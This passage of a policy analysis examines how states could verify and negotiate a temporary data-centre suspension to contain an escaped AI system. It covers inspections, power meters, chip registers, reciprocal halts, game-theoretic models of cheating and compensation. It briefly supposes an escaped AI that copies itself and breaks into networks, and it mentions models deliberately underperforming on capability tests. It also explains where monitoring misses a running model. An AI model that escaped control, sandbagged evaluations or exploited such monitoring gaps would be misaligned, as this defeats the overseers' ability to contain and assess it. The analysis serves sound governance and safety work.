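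Seals on the storage drives can also help inspectors check whether a host has captured the system. They can show whether anyone has touched the drives since the inspectors arrived, but not whether anyone copied the weights before then. Inspectors can therefore confirm that the host has deleted a particular copy, but not that it was the last one.

Inspectors can count chips to find out whether any have left the site to run somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart propose that states declare their AI chips and that inspectors look for a random sample of them. Suppose the host has removed 4,000 of its 400,000 chips. Inspectors who check 300 random entries from the register have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the host removed only the 64 chips that one copy needs, inspectors would have to check about 18,000 entries to have the same chance.

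Inspectors can count chips today if they have a register to check against. Counting can't detect chips that the host never declared, and there may be many of those. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. When it searched for the buildings that house the chips, looking only at large sites, it located just 15 percent of the total.

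Signed records would come from the hardware itself. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a private key, a secret number the chip can use to sign statements, such as what software it has loaded. These records are less useful for checking a halted chip than a running one. Inspectors would receive none from a chip that is off, or from one that the operator has disconnected from their network and put to work, so they couldn't use the records to tell the two apart. A counter of operating hours, signed before and after the halt, would show whether the chip had run, provided nobody could reset it. But anyone who extracts the key can forge the records, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

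The proposed remedy is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. This is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can enforce rules, such as which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. In some designs, a break-in destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the simplest version, which only proves where a chip is, would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. It would therefore not be available in an emergency in the near future. Both governments would also have to trust that nobody had built a backdoor into the processor.

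### Services that have to stay on

Few hosts could switch off an entire data center, since it may also hold hospital records or process payments. Scher and Thiergart warn that unplugging a whole site harms outsiders if important non-AI computing shares it. If the AI chips are in separate racks, the operator can unplug those and leave the rest running. Inspectors can confirm this by eye or by camera, and Scher and Thiergart note that chips stacked on a table are plainly not operating.

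Inspection is harder when an essential service relies on AI. If 2 percent of the host's chips stay on for hospitals and banks, 8,000 chips are still running, enough for 125 copies of a model that needs 64 chips. The inspectors then have to find out what those chips are computing, which they would not have to do after a complete shutdown.

Power readings help less here than recent results might suggest. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which gives the site's power draw a steady rhythm that is absent when a model is answering queries. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The most effective disguise they found, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training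 in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 percent.

These power traces were modeled, not measured at a working data center. A more important limitation in an emergency is that the test treats running an existing model as innocent. An escaped system that is breaking into networks or copying itself is running an existing model, as a hospital's diagnostic service does, rather than training a new one. The meter could detect a rogue system that was training a successor, but not one that was not training anything.

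Inspectors could check what a running model does by repeating part of its work. The operator would record the inputs and outputs, and the inspectors would rerun a random sample on computers that both governments trust and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart describe the method for training runs and think it needs years of development. Until it is ready, a host can reduce the problem by moving essential services to sites that were never under suspicion. Services that can't move could run on freshly wiped machines in a separate room, with as few chips as possible and connections only to the customers who need them. These measures would limit what a hidden copy could do, but they wouldn't prove that there isn't one.

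### How ready the larger schemes are

Researchers designed most verification schemes for lasting treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification, meant to work largely independently so that a state that evades one still faces the other five. The first layer is security features built into the chips. Two more use devices outside the chips: network taps that intercept the data passing between them, and analog sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

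Of their six verification layers, Baker and colleagues expect the three that rely on people to give some assurance with little preparation. They think cheats will probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Network taps, for instance, still lack a method for proving that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared. The six layers are also meant to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, whereas a suspension may last 14 days and a few dozen chips may matter. Of the three personnel layers, interviews fit that timetable best. Inspectors could question night-shift workers separately about what they switched off and compare their answers. Whistleblowers may take longer than two weeks to come forward, and the work of foreign intelligence agencies won't reassure a host that fears spying.

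Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of feasibility and development time, made in November 2024.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed | Use during a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year | Tells inspectors what to count |
| Sensors for power draw and network traffic | High | 1–2 years | Show whether chips are working |
| Inspectors who review code | Medium | 1–2 years | Check services left running |
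| Partial re-running of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Checks services left running |
| Data center that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years | Gives inspectors a place to re-run work |
| FlexHEGs that monitor a chip's activity | Medium | 2–5 years | Record what each chip does |

The dates hold only if someone starts the work. A complete register could have existed by the end of 2025, yet Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, still have no known owner. Physical inspection is further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample hardware. The framework's designers think that level isn't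 feasible yet.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, tried to give the two largest AI powers a common vocabulary in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and regard the three as complementary. Judging by the names, site visits and interviews would be oversight, re-running and signed records would be proof, and meters or secure enclosures would be infrastructure. On readiness, they say in their abstract only that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. A government facing an emergency this winter could use little besides meters, seals, cameras and people.

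### How much the host can afford to show

Even simple checks reveal information about the host state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to make a state transparent enough to prove its compliance, but not so transparent that it endangers the state's security. They found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Inspection can satisfy both the requesting state and the host only if the minimum access the requesting state needs before it will believe the host is no greater than the maximum the host can tolerate.

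Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance without seeing what a state wants to keep secret. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither team needed to see the production lines. Similarly, inspectors confirming that a data center is off need access to its electrical supply, cooling and cables, but not to its models.

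Inspecting services that stay on during a suspension raises A sharply, because the inspectors may want to see code, inputs or weights. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, that China "cannot accept verification provisions that require third-party access to confidential model weights". Neutral inspectors would count as third parties. Existing Chinese rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but give outside evaluators no continuing role inside the companies, according to the analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

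The objection may be narrower than it sounds. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favors tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Outsiders could check these records with cryptographic proofs like those described earlier. One commentary doesn't commit the Chinese government, but it suggests that some Chinese experts would accept outside checks that leave the weights hidden. The government's objection also matters little when a site is completely off.

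Inspectors can learn other secrets even at a halted site. An inspector who sees where the breakers and generators are located learns how to disable the site. A chip count can expose hardware the host bought in breach of American export controls, and a host with smuggled chips may refuse inspection for that reason alone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict through managed access, which lets a host shield secrets unrelated to the question being checked. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. But it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals at issue. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full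 access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

Under managed access at a data center, the host could cover the racks and hide the network diagrams while the inspectors work at the switchboard. The inspectors could count chips without recording serial numbers. The power meter could report one average a minute, which is enough to show that the site is off. These averages would omit the one-second rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues use to detect training, so the inspectors couldn't learn about the host's training runs from readings taken before or after the halt. Managed access lowers A without changing B.

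The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be too slow for an escaped AI system. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team enters the country to let it into the site, and the inspection itself may last 84 hours, for a total of eight of the suspension's 14 days. The procedure has also had no real test, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A four-day wait is a bigger problem for AI because an operator can erase a disk in minutes but would struggle to clear a chemical plant in that time. Inspectors would therefore need to cut and seal the site's network connections on arrival and negotiate access to the server racks afterwards.

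### Inspections that served another purpose

Hosts have reason to ask who supplies the inspectors' equipment. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission had no intelligence service of its own and borrowed experts and equipment from governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, including those of the services that protected Saddam Hussein. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had, without the commission's knowledge, hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its remote cameras. The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone.

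By then the inspectors had left Iraq, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998. UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002, under a new commission whose staff the UN itself paid. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years before the reports appeared, so the spying can't explain the whole breakdown, but it gave Iraq's complaints a basis in fact.

The comparison has limits, because Iraq accepted inspection after losing a war and the inspectors needed intelligence to find weapons it was hiding. Inspectors who only check named sites don't need intelligence, but they would still be bringing sealed electronic meters into the most sensitive buildings in the country. One precaution is to bring ten identical meters and let the host choose five to take apart. If all ten are rigged, the host is certain to open a rigged one, and if only one is rigged, the host has an even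 chance of opening it. This assumes that the host's technicians can recognize a modified meter.

### Who could be neutral

A UN body would have the broadest membership, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) already argues that companies' reports on themselves are no substitute for external oversight. But Wilkinson and colleagues write that the UN generally can't override governments on technology and lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI. President Trump's public opposition to "globalist regulation" of AI would also make it hard for the US government to accept UN inspectors on American soil.

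A group of government AI safety institutes would know far more about the systems. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give these institutes formal mandates for crises, beyond their present advisory work. The US think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build technical capacity for verification. Britain's institute has a budget of nearly $90 million, about six times the American institute's, according to Delo. But each institute works for its own government, so the American one can't be neutral when the United States makes the request, and a Chinese host might not regard the British one as neutral either. China has no central AI safety body that could join on equal terms. Delo describes oversight there as spread among the cyberspace regulator and several ministries and agencies.

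A third country could be the most acceptable choice if both governments have a say in picking it. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, the UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to a supervisory commission, and the North Korean and Chinese side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission's teams were to check at ports and airfields that neither side was bringing in reinforcements or new kinds of weapons. The members split according to which side had nominated them, each side accused the other of obstruction, and the teams withdrew in 1956. Inspectors may well split in the same way if each government picks its own neutrals.

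The choice of inspectors depends on what they have to check. Checking switched-off equipment means reading meters, tracing cables and sealing breakers, which takes electrical and network engineers that dozens of countries have. A small state with no frontier AI industry could send a team within a day or two if it had people on call, and the host would have less reason to fear that they would recognize anything worth stealing. Checking services left running takes specialists from the institutes, whom the host will trust less. One solution is to put the third country in charge and let the specialists see only the running machines, under its supervision. The host can admit fewer specialists if it switches off more of the site.

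## Reciprocal suspension

Inspectors can confirm to the requesting state that the host's machines are off, but they do not show the host what the requesting state is doing with its own. In a reciprocal suspension, the requesting state stops comparable computing too, which gives the host less reason to fear being overtaken. The offer also makes the warning more believable, since a government that had invented the danger would have to leave its own data centers idle to maintain the deception.

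### What the requesting state's own halt changes

A state that halts alone for two weeks may lose less ground than it fears. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the US forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at about 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in the United States. If China closed the gap at a steady pace, a 14-day halt by the United States alone would shorten the lead by about 5 to 9 days.

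A halt that runs past day 14 is more worrying. By the same arithmetic, a six-month halt would take 2 to 4 months off the lead. But the requesting state can promise to keep its own machines off for as long as the host's are off. This removes most of the gain from overtaking, however long the halt lasts, though it doesn't protect against theft or attack.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied the second effect in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argued that a state can show a suspicious rival that it is trustworthy by sending a costly signal, a step that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by taking. The possible loss must also be small enough that a state with good intentions will risk it. If the step is very small, both kinds of state will take it and the rival will learn nothing.

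The host in the earlier example loses $0.6 billion by stopping 400 megawatts for 14 days. If the requesting state stops 400 megawatts of its own, it loses roughly the same. A government that invented the danger to hold back a rival would lose about $0.6 billion without gaining on that rival, while one that really feared the escaped system would probably think the money well spent. A matching suspension is therefore some evidence that the request is sincere, but it is imperfect because the requesting state might switch off old chips it hardly uses, or might be ahead and happy with a freeze.

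Suppose a government facing a real danger would offer to halt 90 percent of the time, and one facing no danger would do so 25 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the offer raises the host's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 1 percent to about 3.5 percent. Suppose also that the mutual halt cuts the expected loss from exploitation from $1 billion to $0.3 billion, and the political cost from $0.3 billion to $0.2 billion, because the host's leaders can tell voters that the other side stopped too. The left side of the host's inequality rises from 0.4 to 1.4 and the right side falls from 2.1 to 1.3, so the host narrowly consents. It would have refused if only its estimate of the danger or only its expected losses had changed. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show why a reciprocal halt can do more than a guarantee against exploitation that requires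 no sacrifice from the requesting state.

In a reciprocal suspension, one side has to stop first. The psychologist Charles Osgood, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), recommended that one side begin with a small step that doesn't endanger its security. It should announce the step in advance, invite the other side to reciprocate, and take the step whether or not the other side has agreed. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger. A requesting state could stop one large training run while the host's engineers watch, then ask the host to disconnect the named sites. Once those sites were offline, the requesting state could stop the rest of its share while the host powered them down.

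Osgood was thinking of tensions that had built up over years. A sequence that takes months is useless against an escaped AI system, so in an emergency the steps would have to follow one another within hours. The requesting state can go first because it loses little by suspending alone for a day.

### Cheating during a fourteen-day halt

After both states have stopped, each may be tempted to restart in secret. A simple game shows when a state would gain by doing so. Each state gets 3 points for every day that both halt and 1 point for every day that both run. On a day when only one runs, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. The points are invented and stand for everything a government values, including its position in the race.

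This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do better if both halt than if both run, but on any single day each does better by running, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a payoff table with the same ordering to present the case for racing, then disputes that case.

Over 14 days, two honest states get 14 × 3 = 42 points each. If one cheats from the first day, the other finds out after L days, and both then run until the end, the cheater gets 5L + 1 × (14 − L) = 14 + 4L points. This exceeds 42 only when L is greater than 7, so neither state gains by cheating from the start if inspectors can expose cheating within a week.

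Cheating is harder to deter in the last days. If detection takes three days, a state that restarts on day 12 gets 11 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 48 points, because the halt ends before anyone can respond. Each government can work this out about the other, and if both expect cheating from day 12, neither has anything to lose by starting on day 11. The same reasoning carries back to the first day.

| Days to detection | Total for cheating from day 1 | Total for cheating only in the final days that go unpunished | Withheld reward needed to deter cheating |
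|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 44 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 48 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 42 | 56 | More than 14 |
| 10 | 54 | 62 | More than 20 |

The remedy, shown in the last column, is a reward that each state receives after the halt unless inspectors find that it cheated. Late cheating is no longer worthwhile once the reward is worth more than 2 points for each day of detection time. Neither state should receive the reward until inspectors have had time to check the final day, which with a three-day lag means day 17 at the earliest. Faster checks reduce the reward needed, and meters and seals that inspectors read every day would bring the lag close to one day for large loads.

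An uncertain end date also makes a halt more stable, because a state considering cheating always has something to lose. Suppose each day has a 1 in 14 chance of being the last, so that the halt still lasts 14 days on average. In this game, a state then never gains by cheating if detection takes nine days or less. But hosts are less willing to accept an open-ended halt because they fear being kept suspended.

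The game has two weaknesses. It assumes that the cheated state punishes the cheat by restarting its own machines. In an emergency, some of those machines may contain the escaped system, so the threat is hard to believe, and withholding a reward is a better penalty. The game also assumes that running alone is worth more than halting together. But if a government thinks its own data centers contain a dangerous system, a day of running alone might be worth 2 points to it, which gives it no reason to cheat when it expects the other side to halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the AI race as a whole would raise catastrophic risks so much that even the likely winner shouldn't want to race. A joint team that convinces both governments of the danger therefore makes cheating less attractive and consent more likely.

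### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without inspectors. They were slow to start. In August 1957, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension* (1957) that the United States would consider a suspension of up to two years, but only under certain conditions and safeguards. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced its own halt. It had just finished a series of tests, so it gave up little by halting, and Washington dismissed the announcement as propaganda.

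The American position changed that summer, after experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that supervising a test ban was technically possible. On August 22, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The first year did not depend on a working inspection system or progress on arms control, but any further years would require both.

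Both superpowers tested heavily in the weeks before the halt began on October 31, and the Soviet Union continued testing through November 3. On November 7, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these later Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". If Eisenhower had retaliated at the first violation, as the states in the cheating example do, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

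The governments kept extending the halt to nuclear testing without agreeing on how to verify it. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended it to December 31, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not test again until another country did, Time reported. Opposition was growing in the United States. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had objected that February to halting tests that nobody could reliably detect, according to the summary of his letter in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* quotes Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York, who wanted to resume testing because "we cannot afford to fall behind".

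On December 29, Eisenhower (1959) let the pledge lapse in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. He said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance, and would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments in the meantime. The next day, the Atomic Energy Commission (1959) was drafting a statement on its readiness to test. None of the three governments resumed full tests for another 20 months, though the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos carried out a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields.

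At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on September 1. It set off more than fifty explosions by early November, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests on September 15.

President Kennedy saw this as a betrayal. The Soviet Union must have prepared such a large series of tests in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating, and in March 1962 he said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Moscow attributed its return to testing to tension over Berlin and to tests by France, an American ally that had exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The French tests met the condition for resuming in the Soviet pledge, and Eisenhower had already released the United States from its own commitment. The two readings are compatible, because the Soviet Union broke no promise that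 was still clearly in force but did use the halt to prepare new tests.

Much of this would carry over to AI. The requesting state and the host could start quickly, as Washington did ten weeks after its offer, and the suspension might survive a small early violation if neither side overreacts. Each could also expect the other to rush work through before the deadline and to continue whatever the terms don't cover. But the moratorium could do without inspectors because large nuclear explosions in the atmosphere were detectable from thousands of kilometers away. A few dozen AI chips in a basement are harder to detect, more like the small underground tests that worried McCone. An AI suspension could also require states to switch off machines that earn money every day, which the moratorium did not.

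### Mutual limits now under discussion

Most current proposals for a mutual halt in AI would impose limits lasting years. The strictest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would last until superintelligent AI is safe to build, potentially for decades. They think a Chinese company would catch up after only around six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years if only the two countries paused.

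Under the draft, no one may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and training above 10^22 needs approval and monitoring. No one may keep more than 16 high-end chips (the H100 or its equivalent) outside monitored facilities. States would also restrict research on better AI methods, which cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. States that refuse to join could face sanctions.

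Companies could continue to run existing models, whereas an emergency suspension is needed because a model already running is dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a system that was catastrophic to run, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would be more invasive.

"Plan A", the strategy in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, allows more AI progress. In this scenario, published in July 2026, decisions by the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side's auditors can enter. They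 would then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate and time, and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human minds.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, cites an estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, that would be only about 0.3 percent in any 14 days. The risk could well be higher in an emergency, but a short halt doesn't need the lasting political support that Plan A does. It does need speed, and the scenario is less helpful there. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having detailed rules for making computing visible but no procedures for deciding anything. Even if two governments could see every chip in each other's data centers, they would still have to agree within hours on which ones to stop.

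In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies (Willison, 2026) ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to be able to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The letter doesn't propose a halt or mention one state asking another to suspend, but it is relevant because meters, auditors and agreed measures of capability would be just as useful in an emergency.

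Some of the same people want the United States to move first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same, according to Rodriguez and Cox. This is close to Osgood's method. Slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from them, so the United States would give up less by moving first than it seems to. A suspicious Chinese government might therefore see the move as less generous.

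Some in Washington doubt that China would keep its side of a deal. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes a camp that expects Beijing to concede very little and to draw out negotiations, because delay preserves the status quo. They point to commitments on trade and hacking that China enforced slowly or poorly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the July letter also called it naive about China. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could sign Plan A, run a secret project and come out ahead even if the project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States.

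That last objection is weak against a short halt because, on the figures above, China would gain 5 to 9 days if it cheated throughout while the United States halted. The objection about delay is more serious in an emergency. A host that wanted to keep an escaped system could claim to accept a mutual halt in principle, then spend a week disputing the terms.

Kimmel writes that Beijing may see proposals like Plan A as a covert attempt to contain China's rise, and that a recent article in Chinese state media accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He adds that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way. He polled veterans of official US-Chinese dialogues on twelve possible topics for AI safety talks, and they gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear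 risk, and the use of new models to fix security holes in open-source software.

### What counts as an equal halt

Even governments that wanted a mutual halt would have to agree on what "comparable computing" means. Requiring each side to shut down the same number of megawatts is the easiest rule to check, but it is harsh on the smaller party. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, about 75 percent was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. The data are from early 2025 and cover no more than a fifth of the world's total, so the current ratio may be different. At five to one, each megawatt that both sides shut down is five times as large a share of China's capacity as of the United States'. Counting megawatts also leaves out the age of the chips, and newer chips do far more computing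 for the same power.

The two sides could instead stop equal shares of their AI computing. If the named sites held 10 percent of China's, the United States would stop 10 percent of its own, which would be about five times as much in absolute terms and a strong signal. But the small host in the example would be stopping all the AI data centers it has, 400 megawatts in total, so the requesting state would have to shut down all of its own. No government is likely to agree to that to contain a system in one small country. Equal shares also require both sides to know each other's totals, and the location of a large part of the world's chips is unknown.

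A rule based on capability would halt work on any model above a certain level, which would more directly target what each side fears from the other. AI Futures Project suggests measuring that level with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform. If only American models were above that level, only American companies would have to stop, so a Chinese host would like the rule and Congress wouldn't.

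The last candidate, stopping every copy of the escaped model family wherever it runs, fits the danger best. If the same model is also at large in the requesting state, stopping it there means that the host's compliance prevents a larger share of the harm. But the rule barely affects the race. A requesting state with five leading companies could suspend one company's model while the other four trained their successors, so a host that feared being overtaken would get little reassurance.

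The two halts can be of different types because they serve different purposes. The host has to stop everything at the named sites to contain the system. If the requesting state isn't infected, its halt only has to stop it from pulling ahead, so it could suspend training and let its data centers go on serving customers. AI Futures Project proposes such a rule for a domestic pause, under which companies could use their computing only to answer outside customers' queries. It concedes that they could stockpile training data and that researchers would continue to find more efficient methods.

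The larger problem is proving that each side has complied. AI Futures Project thinks rivals with no preparation might each temporarily have to shut down the large majority of their AI chips, because neither could verify that the other's chips were only serving customers. If monitoring equipment were already in place, a narrower halt that let chips keep serving customers might be credible. Until then, the requesting state would have to offer a more damaging halt than the danger requires. Some governments will find that too great a sacrifice, though it would at least be a costly signal in Kydd's sense.

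Under any of these rules, an equal halt preserves the leader's lead. If China is six months behind when both sides stop, it will still be six months behind when they restart. Some writers nevertheless expect China to welcome a mutual limit. Astral Codex Ten reasons that an enforced tie would favor China because it is losing the race. But the tie in Plan A comes from the shared ceiling, which the follower eventually reaches while the leader waits. The treaty draft has a similar effect because its cap on training is below the scale of some models that Chinese companies have already built. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. A 14-day freeze would not close the gap in this way. On a forum for effective altruists, *alesziegler's quick takes* guesses that China might accept an equal ceiling but not a permanently lower place. Chinese leaders would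 probably accept a short freeze more readily if they were sure it would not turn into a long one.

Many possible hosts aren't competing to develop advanced AI. Malaysia, for example, has large data centers but no company that competes with OpenAI or DeepSeek, so an American promise to stop training for two weeks removes no threat to it, though the promise would still signal that the warning was sincere. Such a host competes with other hosts for customers, who may leave permanently if its data centers shut down while those across the border keep running. It would therefore care more about whether neighboring countries with copies of the same system also suspend. It might also ask the requesting state to lend it computing elsewhere for its hospitals and banks, or to give its officials a say in when the halt ends.

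Both long-term proposals offer such countries something. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Plan A, other states would follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the resulting AI systems, and a share of the wealth they produce, but would have little or no vote. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI by itself. In an emergency it would be necessary, because a small state with one infected data center can undo the efforts of every larger one, and the requesting state's own halt offers the small state very little that it wants.

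## Compensation for economic losses

A host that isn't racing to build advanced AI may care more about its own economic losses than about what the requesting state's machines are doing. Yet repaying those losses in full may not be enough to win its consent. The hypothetical host in the earlier example loses $0.6 billion from the halt but is $1.7 billion short of consenting, because it also fears exploitation and political damage. Full repayment would leave it $1.1 billion short, so the requesting state would have to pay more than the host loses or combine the payment with another measure.

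### What the host loses

| Loss | Evidence | When the amount is known |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Rental prices, power readings | Within days |
| Restart and inspection | Invoices for labor, testing and failed parts | Within weeks of the restart |
| Broken contracts | Contract terms, customers' notices | Refunds within weeks; lost renewals stay disputed |
| Interrupted public services | Hospital and agency records | Delays within days; their cost stays disputed |
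| Lost research time | Staff hours, repeated computing | Direct costs within weeks; the value of the delay stays disputed |

The loss from idle chips is the easiest to price, because chips have published hourly rental rates and the meters that confirm the halt also record how many megawatts were shut off and for how long. A fair claim would subtract the cost of the electricity saved. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, keeping 400 megawatts off for 14 days saves about $11 million.

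Losses under contracts are harder to compensate. A government order often excuses an operator from penalties, so its customers bear the loss. A fund that pays the operator for lost rent and the customers for prepaid rent may pay for the same hours twice. Operators may also lose customers. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen reports Musk's remark that either party can end SpaceX's leases to other AI companies. A customer with such a lease could leave after a two-week outage, but it might have left anyway. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 SpaceX chips even though there had been no suspension.

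Research losses, too, are measurable only in small part, and the rest is open to dispute. Developers regularly save copies of a model in training, so an interrupted run usually loses only hours of work. The developer will claim that it also fell two weeks behind its competitors, a loss that has no market price. This claim would be weaker if the requesting state made a matching halt.

### The invented host's bill

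If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the host's 400 megawatts power 200,000 chips. (The inspection examples assumed one kilowatt per chip, which leaves out most of that equipment.) The 14-day halt idles each chip for 336 hours, or 67.2 million chip-hours in total. At $3 per chip-hour, the lost rent is about $200 million.

Those two figures belong to different chips. Three dollars an hour is close to the market rental price of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53. But an H100 needs only about 1.4 kilowatts with its overheads. A host that owned only H100s would have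 about 285,000 of them and lose roughly $0.27 billion.

Two kilowatts per chip fits Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which come in racks of 72 that draw roughly 120 kilowatts before cooling. These chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the two main models at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour on November 28, and Sen reports that SpaceX had just cut its price from about $15 to between $10 and $12. At SpaceX's new prices, the host would lose $0.67 billion to $0.81 billion in rent.

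A rougher check uses the price of computing per watt instead of a chip count. 고's October news report in Korean, *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"*, cites SpaceX's finance chief as saying that computing is priced slightly above a range of $30 to $50 per watt. The report doesn't give the period, but if it is a year, 400 megawatts at $50 would earn about $0.77 billion in two weeks. The original estimate of $0.2 billion is therefore low, and a host with new equipment could lose nearly four times as much.

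The remaining $0.4 billion of the host's bill is an assumed figure for knock-on losses to customers and the people who rely on them. It amounts to assuming that each chip-hour was worth about $9 to customers who paid $3 for it. The true figure would be lower if many customers could rent elsewhere, and much higher if a payment system failed.

| Assumed knock-on losses | Total at $3 an hour | Total at $11 an hour | Rent as a share of the $3 total |
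|---|---|---|---|
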